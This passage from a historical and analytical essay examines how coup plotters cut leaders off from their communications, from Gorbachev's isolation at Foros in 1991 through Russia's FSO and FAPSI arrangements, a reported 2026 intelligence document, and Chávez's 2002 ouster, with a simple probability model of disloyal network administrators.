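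According to that entry, Beda ordered the special lines linking Yalta and Foros with Kiev, Simferopol and Sevastopol to be switched to manual operation. Callers could then no longer dial directly. An operator had to connect each call, and so knew who was calling whom and could refuse. The operators finished the change at 20:00. The log contains no reason for the change, but Beda was probably closing indirect routes to the residence while keeping the region's lines available for the plotters.

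At 7:45 the next morning, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who ran the General Staff division responsible for the president's nuclear link, was told that a rock slide near Foros had damaged the cable. He had already heard about the Emergency Committee on the radio and drew his own conclusions. When he tried to call his officers, he reached only the government communications department in Yalta, which told him the line was out of order. His superior then made a call, and Kryuchkov's deputy, Ageev, gave permission for a connection. The KGB found the nuclear team's commander, Colonel Vasil'ev, at the holiday centre where he was staying and sent him to Yalta, where he telephoned Boldyrev.

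Beda was much slower to cut off Yeltsin. At 15:14 on 19 August, he ordered Yeltsin's special lines cut, and the operators did so by 15:25. The committee had announced itself at about 6:30 that morning, according to the timeline in Russian Life (2016), so Yeltsin kept them for almost nine hours after that. The delay was probably deliberate at first. Chernyaev and colleagues write that Kryuchkov telephoned Yeltsin several times because he hoped to reach an agreement with him.

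That night foreign leaders began testing the story that Gorbachev was ill. At 22:02 President George H. W. Bush called from Washington and asked for Gorbachev. Beda's deputy, Volkov, suggested that he speak to Yanayev, "the acting President", instead. The Americans refused and said they wanted only Gorbachev. The next day President François Mitterrand of France also asked for Gorbachev, and Volkov again offered Yanayev. Mitterrand ended up asking an operator at Moscow's international exchange whether she had any information about Gorbachev. She had none, and he hung up.

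If Bush or Mitterrand had accepted the offer to talk to Yanayev, they would have been treating him as head of state, so Volkov did not have to impersonate Gorbachev or forge a message from him. Both insisted on talking to Gorbachev, which the plotters could not allow without restoring his line, and this made the official explanation of illness harder to believe.

Bush also asked to speak to Yeltsin on 20 August. Volkov forbade the connection, and the operators repeatedly told Washington that they could not locate Yeltsin's telephone. But the two men did speak. *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later* (Savranskaya, 2011) lists an American memorandum of their conversation on 20 August. The latest the call could have taken place was midnight in Washington, which was about seven the next morning in Moscow, six hours before Beda restored Yeltsin's line. Bush must therefore have reached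 him by another route, unless an operator ignored Volkov's order.

At 13:04 on 21 August the operators restored a line to Yeltsin on Beda's instructions. A few minutes later Beda ordered them to cut the lines to Yazov, Kryuchkov and Yanayev. Kryuchkov was the chairman of the KGB and Beda's own superior. The plotters were already giving up. Yazov had told Kryuchkov that morning that he was quitting the plot, and at 14:15, about an hour after Beda's order, the two of them flew from Moscow to Foros to see Gorbachev. The log does not record whether anyone told Beda to cut the lines. Baranovsky notes that Beda was still dismissed later.

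A newspaper selected the log's entries, and those for 20 August are out of chronological order. The log is still unusually useful because the operators recorded requests and refusals minute by minute, before anyone could know which side would later want credit for them.

### The nuclear briefcase

Kirillov and his colleagues were at Foros to look after what Russians call the *chemodanchik*, or little suitcase. The World (2016) describes it as a black Samsonite briefcase weighing 3.3 pounds, which always had to be within the president's reach. It contained a portable terminal, code-named Cheget, that connected him to the command of the nuclear forces. Nine officers had come to Crimea to run it, six as operators and three as signals specialists. Each 24-hour watch had two operators and one specialist.

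The president could not fire a missile from the briefcase. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, an article from the year after the coup, distinguishes between authorising a launch and enabling one. To authorise a strike, the president sent the General Staff a coded message ordering either an immediate strike or one that depended on confirmation that enemy missiles were on their way. To enable the strike, officers further down the chain entered other codes into the control systems, in some cases at the launch site. The article compares the president's role to legal ownership of the weapons and the military's to possession.

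At least three people had nuclear briefcases: Gorbachev, Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, General Mikhail Moiseyev. Each could send an authorising code. Yazov was a leading plotter, which worried people at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) reported a belief that the plotters had all the launch codes. Time's *Where Was the Black Box?* repeated a claim that the men who arrested Gorbachev had also seized his briefcase and held the release codes for 76 hours. According to Russian Life, Gorbachev's chief of staff, Valery Boldin, took the briefcase away on 18 August.

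The officers in charge of the briefcase gave the prosecutors a different account. It stayed at Foros overnight with Kirillov's watch. On the morning of 19 August Vasil'ev arrived with the relief crew, but the guards turned them away. The General Staff then ordered the whole team back to Moscow. Kirillov's watch left the residence with the equipment by 14:00, and the team flew out at 19:40 in the president's plane. By then the terminal's magnetic memory had been erased, making it useless. The team handed it to representatives of the General Staff at the airport. The officers' testimony is better evidence than Time's third-hand report of a remark by a member of a delegation.

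The sources disagree about what the loss of Gorbachev's terminal did to the rest of the system. Boldyrev testified that the whole system for controlling the strategic nuclear forces stopped working if the president's terminal was disconnected from the central command post. Stepankov concluded instead that the top generals and the KGB controlled the weapons all along, and that a launch did not require the briefcase. Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the commission that supervised the arms industry, said that the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president's authorisation. Tsypkin adds that Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, reached a similar conclusion.

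Both answers come from the same investigation. Boldyrev's testimony and Maslyukov's statement appear in the chapter that Tsypkin translates, and Stepankov published an excerpt from the interviews in the newspaper *Nezavisimaya Gazeta*. An unsigned English account that circulates online, with the same nine officers and the same times, is another version of the prosecutors' text, so it should not count as separate evidence for either answer.

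The two claims may be compatible if Boldyrev was describing the system through which politicians authorised a strike. Losing one terminal could disable that system while the General Staff kept the codes that enabled a launch. His words were broader, but his actions that day fit this narrower reading. According to The Moscow Times, when he learned after 17:00 that the president's link was down, he asked someone to look into it and went home as usual. He would probably have stayed at work if he had believed that his country had just lost control of its nuclear forces.

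It is also unclear what happened to the other two briefcases. Moiseyev claimed in an Italian newspaper that none of the three briefcases would have worked, because he had replaced the codes during Gorbachev's isolation. According to Tsypkin, operators in Moscow deactivated the two remaining terminals after Gorbachev's disappeared, and Yanayev never received one. Tsypkin also cites well-informed sources who said that the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed to stop the plotters from giving orders to nuclear units. After the coup, Moiseyev had good reason to present himself as the man who kept the weapons safe. Tsypkin counts him as a supporter of the coup, but the Los Angeles Times printed a correction the day after its story because his support was not established.

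On 2 September the American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the weapons during the coup. "Absolutely," Gorbachev replied, though he promised additional measures to improve the system. Nunn was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021). If Stepankov was right, the weapons were under control throughout the coup, but Gorbachev was not the one controlling them.

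The briefcase did not give Gorbachev a channel beyond the KGB's reach. Its officers belonged to the General Staff, took orders only from him and were not under the KGB's operational command, but the KGB decided who could enter or leave the grounds and controlled the lines that carried their calls. Tsypkin thinks the deeper weakness was political, because decades of fear had taught the officers and their superiors in Moscow to accept what the KGB was doing.

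### Radios, a video camera and a fax machine

The plotters blocked Gorbachev's outgoing messages more thoroughly than they blocked incoming news. By his own account, he and his family followed events on a small radio that picked up foreign stations. The off-duty officers also learned about the coup by radio. They were staying at a military holiday centre in Alupka without a radio, television or telephone. When guards turned them away from the residence on 19 August, an officer in border guard uniform realised that they didn't know what was happening and gave them a transistor radio. On it they heard that Gorbachev was too ill to govern. They doubted this, because he was due to fly to Moscow that day and nobody had cancelled the flight.

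Gorbachev also had a home video camera. On the night of 19 to 20 August, his family filmed him saying that he was well and that the takeover was unconstitutional. The tape could prove that he was healthy, but someone had to carry it past Generalov's men. The family hid pieces of it, hoping to smuggle them out. The recording reached the public only after the coup had failed.

In Moscow, Yeltsin's supporters had far more ways to communicate. Andrei Dyatlov, a journalist inside the White House, the Russian parliament building, noted that his colleagues were faxing material to foreign newspapers after the committee had banned most of the Soviet press. He could not understand why the telephones still worked and guessed that someone was tapping them. If he was right, the KGB was leaving the lines open to listen in, which also helped Yeltsin's side to organise.

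Other channels were outside the government network. At least one message left the country over a computer network, and Beertema (1991) passed it on to an international discussion group on the evening of 19 August in *Forwarded "as is" from USSR*. Yeltsin climbed onto a disabled tank in front of CNN's cameras. On the morning of 21 August the British ambassador found the radio station Ekho Moskvy still on the air, although another station had tried to take over its frequency during the night, as Braithwaite recorded in *The dog days of the Soviet Union (2)*. Some members of the Russian government had flown to Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, where they could carry on if the White House fell.

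Beda's order to cut Yeltsin's special lines therefore removed Yeltsin's most convenient link to other senior officials, but he still had many other ways to communicate. The same order would have been much more damaging at Foros, where Gorbachev had few alternatives.

### House arrest or "self-isolation"

Some of the plotters and their supporters later denied that they had isolated Gorbachev. Vasily Starodubtsev, a committee member, was among those who claimed that Gorbachev had isolated himself. In this version, he knew what was coming, preferred to stay out of the way, and would have returned to take charge if the committee had won. Supporters of this view also argued that he could have used the telephones in his official cars. Gorbachev's side replied that armed men had sealed off the garage.

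Anatoly Lukyanov, the chairman of the Soviet parliament, made a legal version of the argument. He said that Gorbachev had practically created the committee himself on 28 March 1991, when he asked a group of officials to draft plans for a state of emergency. This is partly true, since the group included most of the committee's future members and gave Gorbachev four sets of proposals. Chernyaev and colleagues reply that he acted on none of them. They add that the law on emergencies covered disasters, epidemics and mass disorder, and required a request or consent from the republic concerned. It gave no group of officials the right to take power from the president.

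Aleksandr Mikhailov, who headed the KGB's press service in 1991, goes further in Diplomaatia's *25 Years After the Moscow Putsch* (2016). He claims that Gorbachev sanctioned the committee's actions, arguing that Kryuchkov, Yazov and Yanayev would never have moved without his permission. Mikhailov, who also calls Gorbachev a traitor, infers this from the three men's characters and offers no evidence about what happened at Foros.

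Gorbachev said he had rejected every demand and proposed to settle the matter in parliament. Chernyaev's diary supports him. In Savranskaya's summary of it, Gorbachev refused to cooperate and demanded to return to Moscow and face the Supreme Soviet (the parliament). Both men had obvious reasons to tell the story this way, so evidence from people outside Gorbachev's circle is stronger.

Much of that evidence also supports Gorbachev. The KGB cut his lines before the delegation had spoken to him. Somebody then invented a rock slide to explain the failure to the General Staff, and Generalov warned that Vasil'ev would not be allowed to leave if he entered the grounds. On the plane back to Moscow, Plekhanov reported to Kryuchkov, the plot's leader, that Gorbachev had refused to declare an emergency. If Gorbachev had secretly been working with the plotters, he might have wanted dead telephones as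 an alibi, but he would hardly have needed Plekhanov to report a refusal to Kryuchkov in private.

How firm his refusal sounded is less certain. Boldin, who had been in the delegation, later recalled that at a discussion in the Kremlin that evening, some of those present still treated Gorbachev's answer as open, and one said that the president was saying neither yes nor no. Chernyaev and colleagues think that two of the envoys had misrepresented a clear refusal. Boldin was also a plotter, and an ambiguous answer would have suited him. Gorbachev could have been a prisoner even if his answer was vague.

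The off-duty nuclear officers could still reach the outside by telephone, because the manager of the holiday centre at Alupka had an ordinary line on the city exchange. After the guards turned them away, these officers knew where Gorbachev was and had reason to doubt that he was ill. Vasil'ev testified that they went back to Alupka as instructed. Gorbachev had no means of asking them for help, and the officers, who were used to obeying the KGB, did not offer it unasked. His isolation therefore depended on people following orders as well as on disconnected lines.

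### Why Gorbachev's silence was not enough

Foros was close to ideal for isolating a leader because it was remote and the KGB both supplied its guards and ran its telephones. Kryuchkov needed to give orders only within his own service, whereas Fellgiebel had to deal with several separate networks in 1944. For three days Gorbachev could not contradict the committee in public or give an order to anyone outside the grounds.

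Cutting Gorbachev's lines kept him from giving orders but did not make anyone else's orders look lawful. The plotters went to Foros to get him to sign a state of emergency or resign, and he refused to do either. They then had to rely on Yanayev, whose hands shook visibly at a press conference on 19 August. Tsypkin argues that senior officers did not want to hand the symbols of power to such a man and risk revenge from Gorbachev or Yeltsin later.

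The committee also made poor use of the lines it controlled. Mikhailov recalls that KGB offices around the country received one secret message from Moscow and learned nothing from it. At headquarters, officers played chess or watched television, and many went home at six. Nobody called back the many officers on holiday. Mikhailov says that the plotters gave the army only verbal orders, and that "a verbal order is not an order to an army man". Officers who receive an unusual order by telephone from a newly formed committee have good reason to want it in writing.

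Meanwhile, officials were refusing by telephone to support the coup. Leonid Shebarshin, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm, learned about the committee only on the morning of 19 August. Sergei Stepashin, a member of the Russian parliament, rang him and pleaded with him to do something to prevent a tragedy. Shebarshin rang Kryuchkov more than once to ask him to stop, and finally told his subordinates not to carry out anyone's instructions without checking with him. General Boris Gromov, a deputy interior minister, told Kryuchkov that Interior Ministry troops would not take part in storming the White House. On the night of 20–21 August, Yazov spoke to the air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who advised him to withdraw the army from Moscow. Yazov then halted a special forces battalion that was moving towards the White House.

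None of these men seems to have been waiting for word from Gorbachev. There is little sign that loyal units stayed in barracks only because his orders could not reach them, which weakens Luttwak's explanation of what a cut achieves, at least in this case. The undecided generals were watching Yeltsin, the crowds and one another, as Singh's theory predicts. Gorbachev's absence even helped Yeltsin, who could demand the lawful president's return without sharing leadership of the resistance with him.

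Isolating Yeltsin early on 19 August would probably have helped the coup more than isolating Gorbachev did. Chernyaev and colleagues write that the plotters had planned this and assigned forces to it, but could not bring themselves to give the order. Isolating Yeltsin would have required arresting him, because even without his special lines he would still have had a fax machine, foreign journalists and a crowd.

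It is uncertain whether even that would have been enough, and two contributors to the Gorbachev Foundation's own study disagree about the coup's chances. Veber writes that it had no chance of success, and cites a poll from 20 August in which 73% of respondents called the committee's actions illegal and 13% approved of them. Chernyaev thinks that most of the population could have got used to the committee if it had won, and that a victory was quite possible had a small, active part of society not resisted. Chernyaev's view seems closer to the evidence. People can think a government illegal and still obey it, and Mikhailov remembers queues outside McDonald's stretching for kilometres while others built barricades at the White House.

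## Who runs the leader's network: Russia since 1991 and other arrangements

Vladimir Kryuchkov could isolate Gorbachev in 1991 because the president's guards and the technicians who ran his telephones both worked for the KGB. Gorbachev and Yeltsin separated the two groups after the coup. Under Vladimir Putin, a single organisation, the Federal Protective Service (FSO), again guards the president and runs his secure lines. The United States and Ukraine assign their presidents' guards and secure lines to different organisations. Under some conditions, this separation protects a leader less than a single organisation would, although it looks safer.

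### From the KGB to FAPSI

The Soviet security police ran the leadership's long-distance telephones for about sixty years. The OGPU, a forerunner of the KGB, set up a government communications department in 1929, according to *FAPSI Day (1991-2003)*, an article on the popular military website Military Review and so a weak source. Its first high-frequency lines, from Moscow to Leningrad and Kharkov, opened in 1930. By the 1980s the KGB had one directorate for guarding leaders and others for government lines, ciphers and electronic interception.

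In September 1991 Gorbachev began to break up the KGB and put government communications under a committee that answered to him. On 24 December, the day before he resigned, this committee became the Federal Agency of Government Communications and Information, or FAPSI, under Yeltsin. Other agencies took over foreign intelligence, counterintelligence, the borders and the protection of leaders, as Hosaka (2022) explains in *Putin's Counterintelligence State*. For the first time in decades, the Russian leader's guards and the people who connected his calls reported to different heads.

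FAPSI, which ran the special government telephones, also had its own troops, radio intelligence units and an Academy of Cryptography, according to Russia's Presidential Library. It supplied the state's leaders with information for decisions on defence, the economy and ecology. The president approved its regulations with the agreement of the defence and security committee of the Supreme Soviet, then Russia's parliament. That gave parliament a small say over the agency, but this helped it little in 1993.

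### Yeltsin cuts off the parliament, 1993

On 21 September 1993, after a long struggle over who should govern Russia, Yeltsin dissolved the parliament by decree. The constitution didn't give him the power to do this, which makes it a self-coup. The Constitutional Court ruled against him, and the parliament declared his vice president, Alexander Rutskoi, acting president. Over the following days the authorities cut off the telephones, electricity and hot water in the White House, the parliament building where Yeltsin had held out two years earlier.

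FAPSI answered to the president, so Yeltsin could have the building's special lines disconnected without a plot inside the agency. Beda's order in August 1991 had cut only Yeltsin's special lines, but in 1993 the ordinary telephones stopped working too. The deputies could meet reporters and speak to the crowd outside, but Rutskoi no longer had a dependable way to call commanders around the country and give them orders as acting president.

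The confrontation continued after the cut. On 3 October Rutskoi urged his supporters to storm the mayor's office and the Ostankino television centre, from which he could have addressed the whole country. They failed to take the television centre, and the next day tanks shelled the White House. Yeltsin's commanders could hear from him throughout but still hesitated. By his own account, his defence minister, Pavel Grachev, asked for a written order before sending in the tanks. Cutting off the other side probably made Rutskoi's rival claim easier to ignore, but it did not make the army quick to obey Yeltsin.

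Yeltsin's chief bodyguard, Alexander Korzhakov, also played a significant part in suppressing the parliament, according to the defence publisher Janes. Yeltsin found Korzhakov useful against political enemies for years, but dismissed him in 1996, when keeping him had become too politically damaging. The FSO then took over Korzhakov's service. While FAPSI was independent, Korzhakov could control who got into Yeltsin's office but did not run Yeltsin's telephones, which limited what an ambitious bodyguard could do alone.

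### How the guards got the lines back

Putin signed a decree on 11 March 2003 that abolished FAPSI from 1 July. He divided its functions among several agencies, including the Federal Security Service (FSB) and the foreign intelligence service, according to *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation No. 308* (2003), a summary by the Russian software association RUSSOFT. He also created a Service for Special Communications and Information to run the authorities' special information systems.

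At first it was unclear who would control the new service. Isachenkov (2003), in *Putin shakes up his cabinet*, reported for the Associated Press that government communications were going to the FSB, the KGB's main successor. Other accounts put the new service under the FSO from the start. Putin made it part of the FSO in August 2004. Isachenkov may have confused the telephone lines with the parts of FAPSI that the FSB did receive, such as much of its electronic intelligence.

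Putin presented the changes as a way to streamline the security agencies. In *Restructuring Security in Russia* (2003), Bacon and Renz called them the most dramatic reorganisation since the KGB's break-up and noted that critics doubted the changes were legal. Parliament amended the law on guarding state leaders on 30 June 2003, the day before FAPSI ceased to exist, according to the list of amendments in the State Duma's *О государственной охране* (1996). The timing suggests parliament was bringing the law into line with the decree.

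The FSO's director still has less power than Kryuchkov had as head of the KGB. The FSB inherited most of the KGB's work against domestic conspiracies, and the National Guard has a large force of its own. An FSO director who wanted to overthrow the president could surround him and disconnect his telephones, but would probably need help to arrest ministers or control Moscow.

The FSO does, however, influence what the president knows. Meduza's *What Putin reads* (2020) quotes regulations that make the FSO's communications service responsible for processing information from state agencies, the media and opinion polls. In 2007 the cabinet also told the FSO to use its regional analytical centres for a system to monitor major national projects. According to a 2026 investigation by the Russian outlet Verstka, relayed by Kyiv Post, the FSO carries out about 500 opinion studies a year, with more than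 400,000 respondents in total. That is about 800 people per study, enough for a reasonable poll of a region. The results are secret, so few outsiders can check what the FSO tells the president about his popularity.

The service's headquarters is also growing. On 31 August 2026 Putin raised the limit on its central staff from 785 to 812, according to The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet. The limit was 725 for almost thirteen years until December 2022. The FSO gave no reason for the latest increase, and the figure covers only central staff, so it does not show how many people work on the president's communications.

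### What a communications engineer saw

The most detailed public account of Putin's communications comes from Gleb Karakulov, an FSO captain who fled in October 2022 and went public the following year. He joined the FSO in 2009 and worked in a field unit that set up encrypted communications for the president and prime minister when they travelled. He counted 183 or 184 trips. His team went ahead of the leader, often with enough equipment to fill a large truck.

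Karakulov said he had never seen Putin with a mobile phone. The prime minister needed secure internet access on trips, but Putin did not, according to the Associated Press report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *‘He’s a war criminal’*. Putin insisted on having Russian state television wherever he went. Karakulov said Putin's only other information came from people close to him, which left him in "a kind of information vacuum".

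Meduza's *‘I consider the president a war criminal’* describes a soundproofed cube about eight feet high, with a workstation and telephone inside, that Karakulov's team brought for secure calls. In October 2022 the team also had to equip a bunker at the Russian embassy in Kazakhstan with a secure line, the first such request Karakulov had received. He said Putin had identical offices in several places, so that official footage did not reveal the president's location.

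The Associated Press reviewed more than six hours of interviews with Karakulov by the Dossier Center, an investigative group that the exiled opposition figure Mikhail Khodorkovsky funds, but did not speak to him directly. The agency confirmed his identity with three sources in the United States and Europe, corroborated his passport numbers, date and place of birth, addresses and relatives' names, and found him on the interior ministry's public list of wanted suspects. It could not verify the details of his defection. The published versions differ slightly on what he told his colleagues. In the Associated Press report he says he is going out to buy souvenirs, whereas in Meduza's summary he says he feels too ill to go shopping with them.

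These checks establish that Karakulov was who he said he was, but they do not confirm everything he said about Putin. He installed the president's lines on more than 180 trips, so he would know whether Putin had asked for internet access. He would know much less about what advisers tell Putin in private, and he had never spoken to Putin himself. His description of an "information vacuum" is therefore partly a guess, although his account generally agrees with others of an increasingly isolated president who avoids phones and the internet.

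If Karakulov is right that Putin carries no phone, the FSO has more leverage over him than its formal powers suggest, because he would have to borrow a phone to make a call outside its network. Not carrying one would also protect him from foreign intelligence services, which could otherwise try to hack or locate it.

After his escape, Karakulov described colleagues who adored Putin and called him "Boss". He thought others might share his doubts, but he had no way to find them. Mikhail Zhilin, an engineer at a regional FSO centre in Siberia, crossed into Kazakhstan separately that autumn. Kazakhstan sent him back, and a Russian court sentenced him to six and a half years in a penal colony. Neither man is known to have tried to cut a communications line. An unhappy technician can leave more easily than he can isolate a president, because to isolate a president he would have to trust colleagues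 who might report him.

### The intelligence document of May 2026

On 4 May 2026 several outlets reported on a document they attributed to the intelligence service of an unnamed European Union country. Important Stories published the full text in *Vladimir Putin fears an assassination attempt and a coup* (2026). According to the document, the Kremlin had been worried since early March about leaks and a possible coup, and Putin particularly feared that members of the elite would try to kill him with a drone.

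Several of the measures it lists concern communications. People who work near Putin may use only devices without internet access. A secret decree requires the FSO to approve any publication involving the president. Putin sometimes works for weeks in bunkers, particularly in the Krasnodar region, while Russian media show prerecorded footage. The FSO has also put surveillance systems in the homes of his cooks, photographers and bodyguards.

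Each measure has an ordinary protective purpose, since a cook's smartphone or an announcement of a trip could reveal Putin's location. But the same rules would also make him easier to isolate. Gorbachev's family filmed him at Foros but could not get the tape out. One employee with a smartphone could now send such a video in minutes, but not if nobody near the president has one. The power to approve publications would also let the FSO decide which images of him the public sees.

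Prerecorded footage helps Putin by making his absences harder to notice, but it creates a different risk. If state television regularly shows old recordings as if they were new, plotters could keep showing them after detaining him. Viewers would see nothing unusual, and a commander watching the news could not treat the pictures as proof that Putin was free.

According to the document, Putin also extended FSO protection to ten more senior officers after a bomb killed Lieutenant General Fanil Sarvarov in Moscow in December 2025. The service had previously protected only one military commander, Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff. The ten include three of Gerasimov's deputies and the heads of military intelligence and the national defence management centre. If this is accurate, the service that runs Putin's lines also guards several of the officers he would call in a crisis. Its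 guards could protect the officers from plotters or, if the FSO had joined a plot, help keep them from answering him.

The outlets had reasons to take the document seriously. Important Stories said that its source held an official position in a European government and was risking his or her career. A month earlier, a former FSB officer had told the outlet that the FSO, not the FSB, was behind internet shutdowns in Moscow. The outlet had not published the claim because it lacked a second source, and it treated the document as that source. This corroboration is helpful but limited, because an FSB officer has an interest in blaming an unpopular policy on another agency, and the document could draw on someone in the same circle. According to LB.ua, a Ukrainian outlet that relayed the story, people who know Putin separately told the Financial Times that the shutdowns were at least partly connected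 with his security and with defence against drones.

There are also substantial reasons to doubt the document. Nick Paton Walsh wrote for CNN, in *Unsettled Kremlin tightens security around Putin amid assassinations and coup fears*, that European agencies had strong motives to suggest strife in the Kremlin. The document names Sergei Shoigu, a former defence minister, as a coup risk without giving evidence. Paton Walsh also found it odd that an intelligence service would forewarn the Kremlin of a possible coup. According to bne IntelliNews' *Moscow coup claims, drone strikes and V-Day celebration nerves*, this was the main objection to the document.

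The Russia specialist Mark Galeotti told DW that the coverage looked more like a psychological operation to make the Russian elite paranoid than a serious assessment. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project cautioned that the writers would have needed unusually deep access to Kremlin discussions, according to the Straight Arrow News article *Putin tightens security amid coup fears inside Kremlin*. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, had seen no independent evidence that Putin feared a coup, according to its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 4, 2026*.

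In Meduza's *Signal or scoop* (2026), the political analyst Andrey Pertsev disputed the claim about bunkers. In the preceding two or three weeks, Putin had attended several events a week, some with hundreds of people present. Recordings could not have replaced him at those events, though they could still have been used at other times. Pertsev also doubted that Shoigu had enough supporters left in the army to attempt a coup. That autumn, in *Gerüchte aus der Blackbox Kreml* (2026), he argued that leaks from the Kremlin may be planted but still deserve attention under certain conditions.

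The document's claim about a rule on staff phones is plausible because it fits Karakulov's account and earlier reports that the Kremlin avoids smartphones. The FSO's reported control over publications would be based on a secret decree that no outlet has published. The claim of a coup risk from Shoigu has the least support. Several outlets reported the document on the same day, but this adds little evidence because they all worked from the same text.

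### Countries that separate guards from lines

In the United States, the Secret Service guards the president and the White House Communications Agency provides his communications. The communications agency is a military unit that began in 1942 as a detachment of army signals troops. It belongs to the Defense Information Systems Agency, part of the Defense Department, and takes its daily direction from the White House Military Office. The Secret Service belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, so a disloyal head of the Secret Service would have no authority to order the president's lines cut.

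The separation is incomplete in practice. Both organisations travel with the president and have to coordinate closely, and the communications agency also supports the Secret Service. Guards can also keep technicians out of a room. But the two groups have separate career paths and commanders, so plotters would have to recruit people in both or deceive one of them.

Ukraine inherited the same Soviet system as Russia but put the leader's communications and bodyguards under separate agencies. Its secure lines first passed to the Security Service of Ukraine, the local successor to the KGB. A 2006 law moved them to a new State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection, which the Cabinet of Ministers directs. The president's bodyguards belong to the State Guard Department, which answers to the president.

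| Country and period | Who guards the leader | Who runs the secure lines |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, to August 1991 | KGB | KGB |
| Russia, 1991–2003 | Separate guard services, later the FSO | FAPSI |
| Russia, since 2004 | FSO | FSO |
| United States | Secret Service | White House Communications Agency |
| Ukraine, since the 2006 law | State Guard Department | State Service of Special Communications |

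South Korea's presidential guards, like Russia's, also administered secure phones, which were later at the centre of a dispute. The United States and Ukraine separate guarding the leader from running the leader's communications, but neither arrangement has faced a palace coup in which one half turned against the leader. The case for separation therefore rests mainly on reasoning about what plotters would need.

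### One administrator or three

A leader can also divide the lines themselves among several network administrators. Suppose that over some period each administrator turns disloyal with probability 0.1. If the leader has one shared network, its administrator can isolate him with probability 0.1. If he has three networks and the administrators' loyalties are independent, plotters can isolate him only if all three turn:

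P(all three disloyal) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Out of a thousand leaders with one network, 100 would be at risk of isolation. Out of a thousand with three, one would be.

The extra networks also give the leader more people who might betray his secrets. If he discusses sensitive matters on all three, one disloyal administrator is enough for a leak:

P(at least one disloyal) = 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

The leak risk was 0.1 with a single network, so it has nearly tripled. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the leader weighs the two dangers.

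Most of the benefit comes from adding a second administrator, which cuts the isolation risk from 0.1 to 0.01 and raises the leak risk from 0.1 to 0.19, a change of 0.09 in each. A third cuts the isolation risk by only another 0.009 and raises the leak risk by another 0.081. By this arithmetic, a leader should add a second administrator if he thinks isolation is worse than a leak, but a third only if he thinks it is more than nine times worse. A president who expects a coup might think so, but one who is running a war and discusses military plans by telephone every day might not.

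Encryption can improve this trade-off. If the leader's own staff hold the keys and the administrators carry only encrypted signals, a disloyal administrator can cut a line and see when it is in use, but cannot understand the conversation. The leader then has to trust whoever makes the equipment and looks after the keys. If one office supplies the keys for all three networks, it may be able to listen to or disable all of them.

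The figure of 0.001 also depends heavily on each administrator deciding independently, which is unlikely among senior officials of one regime. They may have trained at the same academy or owe their posts to the same patron. During a coup they watch one another, like the officers in Singh's coordination game, so news that one administrator has defected makes the others more likely to follow.

To see the effect, suppose that in one case out of five the three administrators act as a bloc, so that either all of them turn or none does. In the other four cases they decide independently. Each administrator still has a 0.1 chance of disloyalty, but the combined risks become:

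P(all three disloyal) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0208

P(at least one disloyal) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.271 = 0.2368

The isolation risk is now about 21 times what it would be if the three administrators acted independently, though it is still much lower than with one administrator. The leak risk has fallen only slightly. If the three always act together, both risks return to 0.1, and the leader pays for three networks but is no more secure than with one.

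Networks run by separate organisations can also fail together if they share a cable, a power supply or a building. At Foros the General Staff's nuclear officers depended on KGB exchanges, so the KGB could cut them off without recruiting any of them. A leader who counts the organisations running his networks, without checking what the networks share, may overestimate how many independent lines he has.

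Guards can also isolate a leader without touching the network, by taking away his handset and locking the door. Suppose that any organisation responsible for his protection or his network has an independent 0.1 probability of turning disloyal. If a single organisation did both jobs, his risk of isolation would be 0.1. Splitting the jobs between two organisations cuts that risk to 0.01 if plotters need both, but raises it to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 if either can isolate him alone. Even if plotters had to win over three independent line administrators to cut his communications, the risk would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.1009, because the guards could still isolate him on their own.

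Real cases fall between these two. If the guards are loyal, an administrator who cuts the leader's lines probably only delays him, since the guards can drive him to another telephone or a television studio. Guards who seize a leader have a stronger hold on him, but a loyal administrator may notice that he has stopped answering and alert ministers or commanders, which would leave the guards less time before others start looking for him. Separation therefore probably helps a leader more against disloyal administrators than against disloyal guards.

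This makes Putin's choice to keep his guards and his communications in one agency easier to understand, even after Foros. He has to trust the FSO with his life anyway, and a separate FAPSI would be one more organisation able to listen to him. But a separate agency could also notice if his guards turned on him. Since he reportedly carries no phone of his own, it might be the first to know outside the FSO.

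## Leaders with mobile phones, 2002 to 2023

In August 1991 Gorbachev recorded a video at Foros but could not get it past his guards. By the early 2000s a leader could carry a phone that ran on a commercial network, and smartphones later let him send pictures too. A protective agency that runs the official lines can disconnect them in minutes, but to cut off a private mobile it has to find the handset or get a telephone company to cooperate.

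Six leaders who faced coups between 2002 and 2023 show that commercial mobile phones ended the network administrator's monopoly on carrying a leader's messages. The phones helped leaders much less when their captors had the army's support, and some plotters responded by shutting down networks nationwide.

### Venezuela, April 2002

Hugo Chávez, the president of Venezuela, lost power even though his order reached the commanders he needed. As several hundred thousand opponents gathered in Caracas on 11 April 2002, he ordered the army to activate Plan Avila, its plan for suppressing serious unrest in the capital. Soldiers had killed at least 277 people under the same plan in 1989. According to *The Untold Story of Venezuela's 2002 April Crisis* (Caracas Chronicles, 2004), written by an opponent of Chávez, the commander of the army and the head of the unified military command refused. Other officers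 then turned against him, and early the next morning he gave himself up at Fuerte Tiuna, the army's main base in the city.

Chávez still had a telephone during the negotiations that night. Caracas Chronicles' *Six years on* (2008) describes him calling General Francisco Usón by mobile at half past midnight to ask why he was not yet on a plane to Cuba. They spoke six times before morning. Usón later wondered whether he had inadvertently revealed to Chávez that nobody was in overall command at Fuerte Tiuna. If he had, Chávez learned something valuable at a time when few officers would take his orders.

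The country's highest-ranking general then announced on television that Chávez had accepted a request to resign. Caracas Chronicles puts the announcement at about 2:40 a.m., and Wilpert's *An Account of April 11-13, 2002, in Venezuela* puts it at 3:30. But Chávez had not signed a resignation letter, and he was now in custody.

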